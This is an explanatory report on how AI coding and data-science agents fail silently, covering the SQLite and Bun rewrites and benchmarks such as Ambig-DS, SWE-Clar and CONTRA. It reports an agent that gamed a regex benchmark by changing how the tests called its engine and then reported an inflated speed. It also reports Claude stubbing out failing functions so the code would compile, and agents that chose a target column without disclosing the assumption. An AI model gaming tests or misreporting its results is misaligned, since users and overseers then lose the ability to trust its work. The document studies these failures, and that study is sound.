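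On the other hand, fast lookup is much of the reason for having an index. Any database programmer would guess this requirement, unlike some of the arbitrary rules in Haing and colleagues' experiment. A user who must state every such requirement has to think of them all first, including the ones that seem too obvious to mention.

FrankenSQLite's developers had written down a speed requirement. Their *Plan to Port SQLite to Rust*, which a longer specification later replaced, divides the work into eight phases. In the sixth, the program has to come within a factor of three of SQLite's speed on TPC-B, a standard benchmark of small transactions. The README puts the running code at phase 4, so that target did not yet apply, but phase 4's task list already included "index selection". The developers' prompts are unknown, so the models may or may not have been given the target.

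The plan's checks for phase 4 could easily miss the fault. They required no performance regressions, but a program that is slow from the start passes that check as long as new versions are no slower than the last. The plan also replaced SQLite's own test scripts with new Rust tests and a system that runs the same queries on SQLite and the rewrite, then compares the rows and error codes. SQLite is an excellent reference for answers, but comparing rows cannot detect that one program took 20,000 times longer to find them. Phase 6 also called for comparing the output of `EXPLAIN`, which shows the steps a database will take to answer a query, and that would probably have exposed the missing tree search.

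The fault is silent during development, when it is easy to repair, because someone trying out the program on a small table would not notice an 18-millisecond lookup. The strongest reason to doubt the word "silent" is that people do notice slowness once the table is large. The same line of code makes each lookup slower as the table grows, until the application times out. The rewrite clearly failed to do what was asked, because it exceeded the project's own threshold of a factor of three. If no threshold had been stated, a rewrite that ran 20% slower would be much harder to classify.

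### Asking for speed with a benchmark

A speed requirement stated as a benchmark still checks only a sample of inputs. *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol that worked for a month on a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. Its target was rebar, a collection of speed tests. The agent had instructions not to tailor the engine to those tests, but little supervision. It eventually reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as Rust's standard one.

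On a second set of benchmarks that the agent had not seen, the engine was ten times slower than Rust's, excluding cases that took too long to finish. The author then told the agent that a hidden set of benchmarks existed, and the gap narrowed to 2.4 times. The original figure was also wrong, because the agent had changed how the tests called its engine. Once the author undid this change, the engine was 1.5 times slower on rebar too. In a later version, one search that was supposed to count matches returned the count without reading the text.

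The author describes these numbers as quick and error-prone, and deliberately left out stronger safeguards. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that a lookup benchmark alone would have fixed the SQLite rewrite, because an agent could have made the benchmarked query fast and left others slow.

### The port of Bun

Two months after the SQLite analysis, another model-written Rust program turned out very differently. Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused a steady stream of crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days that May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is an interested party's account.

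Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at public prices. They followed a written guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust and kept the original structure file by file. Two more copies reviewed each change. Sumner also read much of the code and spent most of the 11 days watching for problems in the process. For example, when Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, Claude took this to mean it could replace the functions containing errors with empty stand-ins, which would have compiled but done nothing useful. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

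Bun's existing tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and run on Bun as any user's program would, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, calls this crucial to the project because the tests could serve as a conformance suite, a set of checks that any implementation has to pass. On Linux the tests made 1,386,826 assertions, each comparing a result with an expected one. At first 972 test files failed. Sumner merged the port when all of them passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

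One test checked that Bun returned an error when given a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep. The test failed because the new Rust code used less memory for each level and read the file successfully.

### Faults that a million assertions missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In Zig, the line

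`assert(insertStale(file) == expected)`

In simplified form, an `assert` line in the original code adds a file to a list and checks the result. Claude translated `assert` as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looks equivalent, but Rust removes the whole line from the version that users get. As a result, the file was never added, and some React projects broke when a developer edited them. The debug version worked because it keeps the line.

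Another regression, like the SQLite fault, appeared only at scale. Bun keeps a list of long file names in blocks of 2,048, but the port used a temporary value of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it and crashed. A third regression was trivial, but it was a silent failure in the strict sense. The update command printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr` because Bun treated part of a colour code as text.

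The 19 are only the regressions people had found before the first stable release. A third-party changelog, *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), records that the developers patched 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge, but not whether the port caused any of them. Bun's announcement of version 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, lists more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), from 4 September, lists another 202. Many of these must be old bugs or unrelated to the translation, so the totals don't give a defect rate for the port.

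Judging by the public evidence, users had little to complain about. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner said that Claude Code started 10% faster and "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison inspected a copy of Claude Code and confirmed that it contained the Rust version, so that version was running on millions of devices. When the cloud company Prisma tested a known memory leak, the last Zig version passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds. In Sumner's own benchmarks, the Rust version was 2% to 5% faster.

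### Why the outcomes differed

The tests are the obvious explanation. Bun's developers had written theirs over several years in response to real use and bugs, before any model started on the port, so Claude's misunderstandings could not have shaped them. FrankenSQLite's developers chose to write new tests along with the new code. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely concludes that a project like Bun's needs an extremely robust test suite, an engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how good the result will be.

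However, the method of translation may matter more for speed than the tests do. Claude copied Bun's design piece by piece, and a program that takes the same steps as the original will usually take about as long. FrankenSQLite's developers deliberately avoided a translation and used the C code only as a guide to behaviour, because they wanted a new design that let several users write to a database at once, which SQLite does not allow. A faithful translation of SQLite's query planner would have included the line that treats `id` as the row number, even if nobody had tested for it.

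Bun's assertions might not have caught a slowdown either. Some tests have time limits and others check for memory leaks, but Sumner had to measure speed separately. A version of Bun that took twice as long to do everything might well have passed.

The projects also differed in model, budget, amount of review and stage of work. KatanaQuant measured an unfinished program, while Bun reached the public after months of repairs. Both became known because of how they turned out, one as a warning and the other as a success, so they can't be used to estimate how often rewrites by models go wrong. Separating the effect of the tests from the effect of the method would require having the same model rewrite SQLite twice with the same tests, once by translating it and once from a new design.

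## Data-science agents that predict the wrong quantity

Unlike a request to rewrite SQLite or Bun, a request to predict something from a table of data comes with no original program to consult. The agent has to work out from the request and the data which quantity the user wants, and neither may make that clear. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents in such cases pick a quantity and carry on without telling the user.

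Their tasks come from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. Each task has a training table, which includes the quantity to predict (the target), and a test table, which leaves it out. The agent writes code that learns from the training table and saves predictions for the test table. The original requests state both the target and the scoring rule. The researchers paired each original with a version that left either the target (51 pairs) or the scoring rule (61 pairs) unclear. They graded both versions by the original rule, so a lower score on the second version reflects the missing information, not a harder test.

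### Two columns of bike rentals

One original task is to forecast hourly demand for rental bikes by predicting `count`, the total number of rentals, which is a column in the training table. In the ambiguous version, "predict count" becomes "predict value", and the table has two candidate columns, `val_1` and `val_2`. `val_1` is `count` renamed, and `val_2` is a decoy. The weather and calendar columns now have names like `f_01`, and the sample output file uses only the label `prediction`.

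The decoy contains the same numbers as the real target in a different order. If the real counts for three hours are 16, 40 and 200, the decoy might have 200, 16 and 40. A randomly ordered decoy would be easy to spot because no program could learn to predict it. The researchers sorted the rows by a mix of other columns that had little to do with the real target, assigned the values in that order, and added noise until the decoy was about as predictable as the target. On 7 of the 51 tasks, one was still noticeably easier to predict than the other.

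The researchers had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro use their general knowledge and look for patterns over time, such as the rush-hour peaks one might expect in real bike demand. The models identified the right column on 57% of the tasks, which is not reliably better than guessing.

Gemini 3 Flash added `val_1` and `val_2` and predicted the sum instead of choosing one as the target. It inferred that they were `casual` and `registered`, two columns in the original Kaggle data that add up to `count`. But the two columns contain exactly the same numbers, which counts of two different groups of customers would not. Their sum is on average twice the real demand. The program ran and produced a valid file, but its score fell from 0.937 on the clear version to 0.692. When the agent could ask which column was the target, the score returned to 0.937.

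### How often the agents chose wrongly

Stoisser and colleagues state a rule for when an agent should ask. Let *o* be what the agent can observe, meaning the request and the data, and let *C(o)* be the set of reasonable readings that fit it. Then:

ask if and only if |*C(o)*| > 1

The agent should proceed without asking in the original bike task, where *C(o)* contains only `count`, but should ask in the altered version, where it contains at least `val_1` and `val_2`. People and models reviewed every altered task and kept only those where the choice between readings affected the result, so the rule does not require questions about trivial details.

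In the first test the agents had no way to ask, but they could still mention an assumption in their closing message. In the second, they could inspect the data and then ask one question of fewer than 50 words before building anything. These are the results for the tasks with an unclear target, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, one question allowed | Score, clear task | Score, no question | Score, one question allowed |
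|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

When the agents asked no question, they predicted the wrong target on 39% to 63% of the tasks. Most of the remaining runs predicted the right target, and a few failed visibly by running out of time or producing an unusable file.

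These error rates may partly reflect luck. If two columns are equally plausible, even a capable agent has to guess, and it will be wrong about half the time. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano each made equal numbers of right and wrong choices, which is consistent with guessing. GPT-5.4 did worse than chance, with about 14 right and 32 wrong, as did Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 13 and 30. The order of the columns may be part of the reason. The real target was `val_1` on 31 of the 51 tasks, so an agent that always chose the last column, where tables often keep the target, would be wrong 61% of the time. The differences between models are therefore weak evidence of which one understands requests better.

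The researchers reply that they use the original target only for scoring and do not expect an agent to guess it. They are measuring how often agents fail to tell the user that there was a choice. By that standard, an agent that guessed right without mentioning the choice is equally at fault. The failure rate is then far higher than 39% to 63%, because 85% to 94% of the runs ended in a valid prediction of one target or the other and hardly any came with a warning.

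Stoisser and colleagues checked this by having a model read each agent's working notes and closing message. At most 4% of any agent's messages presented the target as an assumption that the user could change. They write in their introduction that no agent flagged the ambiguity, which is slightly too strong. Many of the agents had noticed the ambiguity, however. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly acknowledged it in its notes or code in 64% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42% and GPT-5.4 in 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, where it often recognised that a bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway.

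In 75% of its closing messages, Gemini 3 Flash named the target it had used, without suggesting that it might be wrong. GPT-5.4 did the same in 65%. A user who knew what the columns meant could have caught the mistake from those messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 named its target in only 12%.

### What one question achieved

Another model, also from the Claude Haiku family, answered the agents' questions. It was given the right target but instructed to answer only what the agent literally asked. When agents could ask one question, both Gemini models and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped choosing the wrong target, and every model regained more than half of its lost score.

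GPT-5.4 asked a question on 94% of the tasks but still chose the wrong target on 24% of all tasks. GPT-5.4 Nano asked a question on every task and chose the wrong target on 18%. Some of their questions may not have been about the target, in which case the literal answer would not have helped.

On tasks with an unclear scoring rule, agents made a different kind of mistake. In one competition, the goal is to predict which requests for a free pizza will succeed. The original rule rewards ranking successful requests above unsuccessful ones, so the agent should submit probabilities. Without the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted only zeros and ones, which would suit a rule that counts correct answers. This loses the ranking within each group, since a request with a 45% chance and one with a 5% chance both become 0. The score fell from 0.589 with the rule to 0.340 without it, and rose to 0.609 when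 the agent could ask for clarification.

Across the 61 tasks, the agents built a program for the wrong scoring rule in 5% to 18% of runs. More often, they made no real attempt and submitted something like a copy of the sample file or the same prediction for every row. GPT-5.4 did this in 8% of runs and GPT-5.4 Nano in 49%. Stoisser and colleagues also count these submissions as silent failures, but the missing scoring rule is a doubtful explanation for many of them. Letting the agents ask a question reduced the rate of these submissions from 21% to 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the rate stayed at 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and hardly changed for GPT-5.4 Nano.

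### Asking too often and too seldom

An agent that always asks would do well on the ambiguous tasks but would also interrupt users whose requests were clear. The researchers therefore gave the agents the same chance to ask on the original tasks, and tried two prompts. The permissive prompt said the agent could ask one question. The conservative prompt added that it should ask only if it could not solve the task from the request and the data, and that unnecessary questions would be penalized. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the agent asked on ambiguous tasks, ideally 100%, and the second is how often it asked on clear ones, ideally 0%.

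| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Scoring rule, permissive | Scoring rule, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

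With the permissive prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question on every task, clear or ambiguous, so its questions did not show that it had noticed an ambiguity. On the clear tasks with a stated target, 88% of its questions were about matters of taste. Gemini 3 Flash mostly asked for things outside the task, such as modelling advice.

The conservative prompt nearly eliminated unnecessary questions. When the target was unclear, both Gemini models still asked almost every time they should have, but when the scoring rule was unclear, three of the five models almost entirely stopped asking. This may be because two candidate columns force the agent to choose one, while a program can train and save its predictions without anyone deciding how they will be scored. The notes support this explanation, since no agent explicitly acknowledged a missing scoring rule in any run, and at most 9% of an agent's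 runs contained even a vague reference to it.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt was well calibrated on both sets of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the conservative prompt came fairly close. It never asked needlessly, but it missed 6% of the unclear targets and 30% of the unclear scoring rules. The other four models did badly on the scoring-rule tasks with either prompt. They asked questions on at least 87% of the clear ones with the permissive prompt and on at most 16% of the unclear ones with the conservative prompt.

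### Whether the agent should always ask

The rule ignores the cost of a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent should ask only if the expected improvement in the result is worth more than the user's time and effort, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses much the same test. GPT-5.4's runs in the bike-sharing set of tasks show how this works. They scored 0.85 on average with the right target and 0.14 with the wrong one. If the two targets are equally likely, a question that settles the matter is worth about:

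0.85 − (0.85 + 0.14) / 2 ≈ 0.36

The agent should ask the user which reading is right when the burden of interrupting them is less than 0.36 on the same scale. If the wrong reading would have scored 0.83, asking would gain only 0.01, and the agent should probably choose a reading itself.

This is a better rule for a busy user, but it depends on the agent's own estimate of what the user might mean. An agent that has not noticed a second reading will assign it zero probability, calculate that asking a question has no value, and go ahead. That was the main problem with the missing scoring rules. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, where the agent obviously lacks information about the user.

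Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, object that users sometimes leave a choice open on purpose. Someone who asks about the "relationship between" two quantities may be happy to let the system choose a suitable statistic. They argue that the system should make a reasonable choice and disclose it, and ask only when it has no reasonable basis for choosing. That works well for choosing a statistic, but it doesn't justify what the agents did in the bike task, which was to choose a column without any basis for preferring it and without presenting the choice as an assumption.

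### Ambiguity that nobody planted

The tasks in *Ambig-DS* are artificial, since real users rarely call a column `val_1` and don't add a decoy to their own data. The answers were always immediate and truthful, whereas a real client may be away, misunderstand the question or not know the answer. A real conversation can, however, continue past one question. The 39% to 63% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents mistake the target in practice, and the recovered scores show only that the agents could use the missing information once they had it.

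Ambiguity is common in unaltered requests. Gomm and colleagues had a model classify up to 500 questions about tables from each of 15 existing datasets, and only a small fraction had a single reading. They judged each question as if the system had to find the right table among all the tables in the world, so a larger share would have a single reading for a user working with one known database.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a large US share fund and asked, among other things, how its trading volume had changed. The middle half of the answers spanned more than 10 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half differed by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Both measures are legitimate,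 but a user who ran one agent would have seen only one precise-looking figure.

Specifying the quantity in advance doesn't remove the problem. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified it for three datasets in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, but agents whose work passed an audit still reached opposite conclusions because they made different choices, such as which other variables to account for. Some prompts also encouraged agents to look for a particular result, which added to the spread of conclusions.

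Missing restrictions can be even harder to notice than missing goals. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks with different kinds of information removed or blurred. When the goal was missing or unclear, the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When restrictions were missing or unclear, such as which files were off limits, the agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73.0 points. In half of those cases the request no longer mentioned the restriction at all, so the agent had little chance of respecting it except by luck or by asking. How often agents asked depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself.

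### Database questions with two right answers

People increasingly ask for database figures in English, and a model writes the query in SQL, the standard database language. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a film rental company that wants its "average rental price per day". Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price, $6, by the average rental length, four days, gives $1.50. Both calculations fit the request, and either result looks plausible by itself.

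The researchers built 204 sets of three requests on real databases. In each set, one request leaves such a choice open, and the other two each ask for one of the readings. This makes it possible to distinguish a model that can't calculate a reading from one that can but doesn't mention it. The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to supply queries for other readings that the request supported, so these models had more encouragement to report a choice than the agents in *Ambig-DS*.

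The models still often reported only one reading. In sets where a model answered both specific requests correctly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both answers to the open request 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Each model made the opposite mistake, describing the choice in a specific request as open, at most once in 204 responses. Some choices were much harder to notice than others. When a request asked for the top few items and several were tied for the last place, Sonnet gave both readings in only one of 22 sets.

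The usual benchmarks can't detect this because they accept only one answer per question. Xu and colleagues found that one in ten questions in BIRD, a widely used benchmark of database questions, has a different answer under another reading. One of these asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. BIRD's answer is 2,260, which counts an account again for every transaction, while counting each account once gives 55. The question asks for accounts, so BIRD's answer looks more like a mistake than the result of an ambiguous question. On 79 questions where two of the researchers agreed that both readings were valid, the four models' combined accuracy was 25% by BIRD's answers and 57% if either answer counted.

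Xu and colleagues also tested a method in which the model lists the possible readings of a request and answers each in a separate call, instead of guessing or asking which one the user meant. The software runs all the queries and shows the user every distinct result. If two readings give the same number, the user sees it once and has nothing to decide. On 111 of the open requests, Sonnet gave both answers for 78 with this method, compared with 64 when a single call asked for all the readings. GPT-6 Sol gave both for 62, compared with 47. In a simulated conversation, the method needed 35 to 41 fewer user messages per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The simulated user always recognised which reading it had meant, but a real user may not.

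Showing every answer is practical for database questions because a query usually takes seconds and the user only has to read one more number. The bike agent could also have trained one program for each column, though this would have doubled the training work. But a shop's checkout can't charge both $105 and $94.50 for the same order, so someone has to choose an interpretation before the program is used.

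## Freelance commissions with missing requirements

When a request for commissioned software is ambiguous, the client usually has to choose the interpretation, so a good freelancer asks before building. *SWE-Clar* tests whether coding agents can do the same. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and each job paid at least $4,000. The request in each task leaves out requirements. The agent questions a simulated client, then has to build the program without further help.

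### Questions first, then two tests

GPT-6 Astra extracted 512 requirements that mattered for delivery, about five per task, from the original job posts and the conversations between clients and freelancers. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client. It has the complete requirements and instructions to answer truthfully and correct false assumptions, but not to volunteer requirements the agent hasn't asked about. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks which part the agent wants to discuss first.

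When the agent has no more questions, the researchers freeze the conversation and start two runs from it. In one, the agent builds the program and passes the task only if the program passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers questions about the requirements, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. The runs have to be separate because a question about refunds would remind the agent that the program needs to handle them. Each of the 512 requirements has its own question and its own tests, so the researchers can compare what a model understood with what it built.

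### How much asking recovered

For the two cheapest models, the researchers also ran the tasks with no client contact, and again with the complete requirements supplied at the start. The table shows the share of tasks passed:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| After asking questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking therefore closed this much of the gap for Luna:

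(49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43 / 69 ≈ 62%

The figure for GLM-5.3 Flash is 52%. These figures are low partly because one missed requirement fails a whole task. When each requirement is scored separately, Luna's pass rate rose from 37.5% to 82.7% after asking. The rate was 93.2% with everything supplied, so asking closed 81% of the gap.

The 6% probably exaggerates how badly Luna does without a client. The tests can only run if the program uses specific names and data formats, and an agent that can't ask has to guess any that aren't in the supplied files. A program that does what was asked but uses a different name fails, like the Pylint patches that lacked a function called `get_annotation`.

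GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models in the main test, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions. It may have had an advantage because it had extracted the requirements and helped write the tests. Luna passed 75% when given complete requirements, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the ranking. In the main test, Luna's model calls cost about a fiftieth as much as Astra's.

The gap remained partly because the agents stopped asking questions too soon. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the others from the project files.

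Another reason is that answers arrive in pieces. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild open-source projects from vague requests, with a simulated client who could reveal the missing details. In one experiment with 50 smaller projects, they added to the request every answer the client could have given, so the agents had nothing left to ask. Four of the six models still passed fewer tests than when the same information was organised into a single specification.

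The timing of the agents' questions also mattered. When *SWE-Clar* let Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash keep asking questions while they wrote the code, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The paper suggests that the agents confused new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code. Another possibility is that agents ask fewer questions when they are allowed to start coding at once. Either could explain why the agents also described the requirements less accurately afterwards.

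### Explained correctly, built wrongly

For 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model, the model explained the requirement correctly but its program failed the tests for it. In one task, a program had to report an error if the historical data was malformed, and return empty results if the data was valid but empty. Luna explained this rule correctly, but its code first converted the input to a list, and in Python `list({})` gives `[]`. An empty dictionary, which is malformed input here, therefore became a valid empty list. The program returned empty results without an error, so a user would conclude that there was no history.

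The models differ little in how often they explain a requirement correctly and then write a program that fails it, but these cases make up a larger share of the stronger models' failures. Luna's programs failed the tests for 18.2% of the requirements, and it had explained a third of those correctly. Astra's programs failed 11.1%, but it had explained about two thirds of those correctly, so better questions would have done little to prevent most of its remaining failures.

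Some of these cases may still be misreadings, because the explanation and the program come from different runs, and a model can interpret the same conversation differently each time. The trading programs do not have this problem, because the model stated the rules and wrote the code in the same run. Models also showed the opposite mismatch for 2.3% to 5.7% of the requirements, explaining the requirement wrongly but writing a program that passed its tests.

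### Asking where sampled programs disagree

*SWE-Clar* leaves it to the model to decide what to ask. An early method for finding questions systematically is that of Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list. The method works as follows:

1. A model writes some test inputs, and software alters them to produce many more.
2. The model writes several programs for the request, and the software runs them all on the same inputs.
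3. If all the outputs match, the method treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
4. If some programs sort upwards and others downwards, the model sees an example of each and writes a question about the difference.
5. The model adds the user's answer to the request and writes the final program.

On 427 short Python problems, the method flagged 140 requests as ambiguous and generated an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. But the participants also saw the test cases with the expected results, so they could often find the answers there. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could use correct answers, but it didn't test whether users could give them without seeing the test cases.

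When the programs disagree because one of them has a bug, the user gets a question about a request that was already clear. The method also fails to produce a question when all the programs share the same unstated assumption, as in Haing and colleagues' experiment.

### Telling open questions from coding errors

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. It first looks for possible questions in the text of the request, then writes programs to check whether the answers matter.

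In the first stage, a model lists questions, each with two plausible answers, in repeated rounds. It sees the list so far in only some rounds, because the list can distract it from questions it would otherwise find. It merges duplicates after each round and stops when two rounds in a row add nothing new or it reaches a limit.

The second stage removes questions in three steps. The model first drops questions that don't concern what the program should do. It then drops questions that the request already answers, but only if it can quote the answer. For example, if the request includes "10% off orders over $100", the model drops the question of how large the discount is.

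The third step runs code. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume answer A and three that assume answer B, and the software runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. Let *o_A(x)* be the output that at least two of the three A programs give for input *x*, and define *o_B(x)* in the same way. The question survives only if, for at least one input where both outputs exist:

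*o_A(x)* ≠ *o_B(x)*

Here is how this would work for the question of whether shipping counts towards the $100. Suppose that one of the A programs has a bug and gives the discount at exactly $100 as well:

| Order | A: shipping doesn't count | B: shipping counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goods $120, free shipping | $108, $108, $108 | $108, $108, $108 |
| Goods $100, free shipping | $100, $100, **$90** | $100, $100, $100 |
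| Goods $95, shipping $10 | $105, $105, $105 | $94.50, $94.50, $94.50 |

On the second order, the two correct A programs outvote the faulty one, so both groups give $100. ClarifyGPT would have taken the faulty program's $90 as a sign of ambiguity. The groups really do differ on the third order, so the method keeps the question. The vote fails if two of the three programs share a bug, and the method would wrongly drop the question if none of the seven inputs resembled the third order.

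In the last stage, the model asks one of the surviving questions, reads the user's answer, and decides whether any of the others still needs to be asked. It can ask up to five questions.

### Results on problems with deleted details

The researchers tested the method on their own benchmark, *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two PhD students took 419 programming problems and deleted one to three details from each. One edited problem is to compute "the square of A + B", which could mean 25 or 7 when A is 2 and B is 3. If the agent asks about a deleted detail, it gets that detail. Otherwise it gets a standard reply that nothing is unclear on that point.

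The table gives GPT-5.5's results, converted to rates per 100 deleted details. The questions counted include those asked about 80 problems with nothing missing. In Ask-or-Assume, a second agent reviews whether the first should ask a question.

| Method | Details found | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 15 | 25 |
| Ask-or-Assume | 20 | 59 |
| ClarifyGPT | 29 | 142 |
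| CONTRA | 37 | 73 |

CONTRA found the most details and asked about half as many questions as ClarifyGPT. Half of CONTRA's questions were useful, compared with a fifth of ClarifyGPT's. The F1 score combines the share of details found with the share of useful questions, and is high only if both are high. Averaged over four models, F1 was 41.2% for CONTRA, 27.3% for Ask-or-Assume and 20.4% for ClarifyGPT. CONTRA still missed more than 60% of the details.

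GPT-5.5 found more than twice as many details with CONTRA as when it decided for itself what to ask, but the share of problems it solved with a working program rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%.

One likely reason is that a model can often guess a deleted detail, especially since the original problems are public and may have been in its training data. Another is that some of the deleted details were hardly necessary. One problem was to find a shortest palindrome that starts with a given text, and the students deleted the example showing that ABC becomes ABCBA. A model then returned ABCCBA, a palindrome that is one letter too long. Fang and colleagues blame the deletion, but the problem still specified a shortest palindrome, so the model didn't need to ask for clarification.

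The models also noticed some gaps much more often than others. In a test of five models without extended reasoning, three asked about every missing rule for rounding or precision. None of the five asked about more than one in eight of the missing rules for comparisons, such as how to break a tie. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness with ties in database queries.

### What a needless question costs

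CONTRA writes six programs to check each candidate question, which is slow and expensive. A version that checks a question only when it is about to ask it needed 66% to 96% fewer checks. Its F1 barely changed with three of the four models, but fell from 50.5% to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers also built a Claude Code plugin that reviews a change after the agent makes it and lists the choices the request left open. In their demonstration, a developer asks the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent reports that Brotli is included when available. The plugin's review shows that Brotli support needs a newer version of another library than Requests requires, so some users would get no Brotli and no error message. It also shows that the agent enabled every format the other library supports, not just Brotli,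 and includes a test that demonstrates the difference. The coding took 40 seconds and cost $0.47, and the review added 105 seconds and $0.23.

Across 40 small changes to real projects, the plugin listed 262 choices, 116 of which the agent's own report had left out. That is more than six per change for a developer to read. Fang and colleagues leave measuring the effect on developers' effort to later work, so we don't know how many of the choices were worth reporting.

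Attention is harder to price than computing time, and *ClarifyCodeBench*'s main score shows how easily a benchmark can get the balance wrong. A useful question earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points if it is the agent's *i*-th question, so 1 point for the first and 0.63 for the second. The score is the agent's total divided by the highest total possible with that number of questions. Suppose two details are missing. An agent that asks a useless question and then a useful one scores:

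0.63 / (1 + 0.63) ≈ 0.39

An agent that asks one useful question and stops scores 1, although it too has found only one of the two missing details. Most users lose less from spending a few seconds on a useless question than from a program that silently does the wrong thing. A second score compares the number of questions asked with the number needed, but it only partly corrects this problem.

Whether an agent asks at all depends heavily on its instructions, as it did for the data-science agents that guessed which column to predict. The *SWE-Clar* agents had explicit orders to clarify missing details. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested weaker encouragement in *Ambig-SWE*. They had GPT-4o shorten the issues in SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents either the full or the shortened text. One prompt said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and another said that asking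 was critical to success. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is how often the agent asked about a complete issue and the second is how often it failed to ask about a shortened one, so both should be 0%.

| Model | May ask | Asking is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 36% / 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 93% / 6% |
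| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds with the stronger prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama mostly made fewer of one kind but more of the other, and Qwen never asked a question. These models are from 2024 and 2025, but the test was easier than real work in one respect, because GPT-4o removed more code and error messages from the issues than are missing from naturally vague ones.

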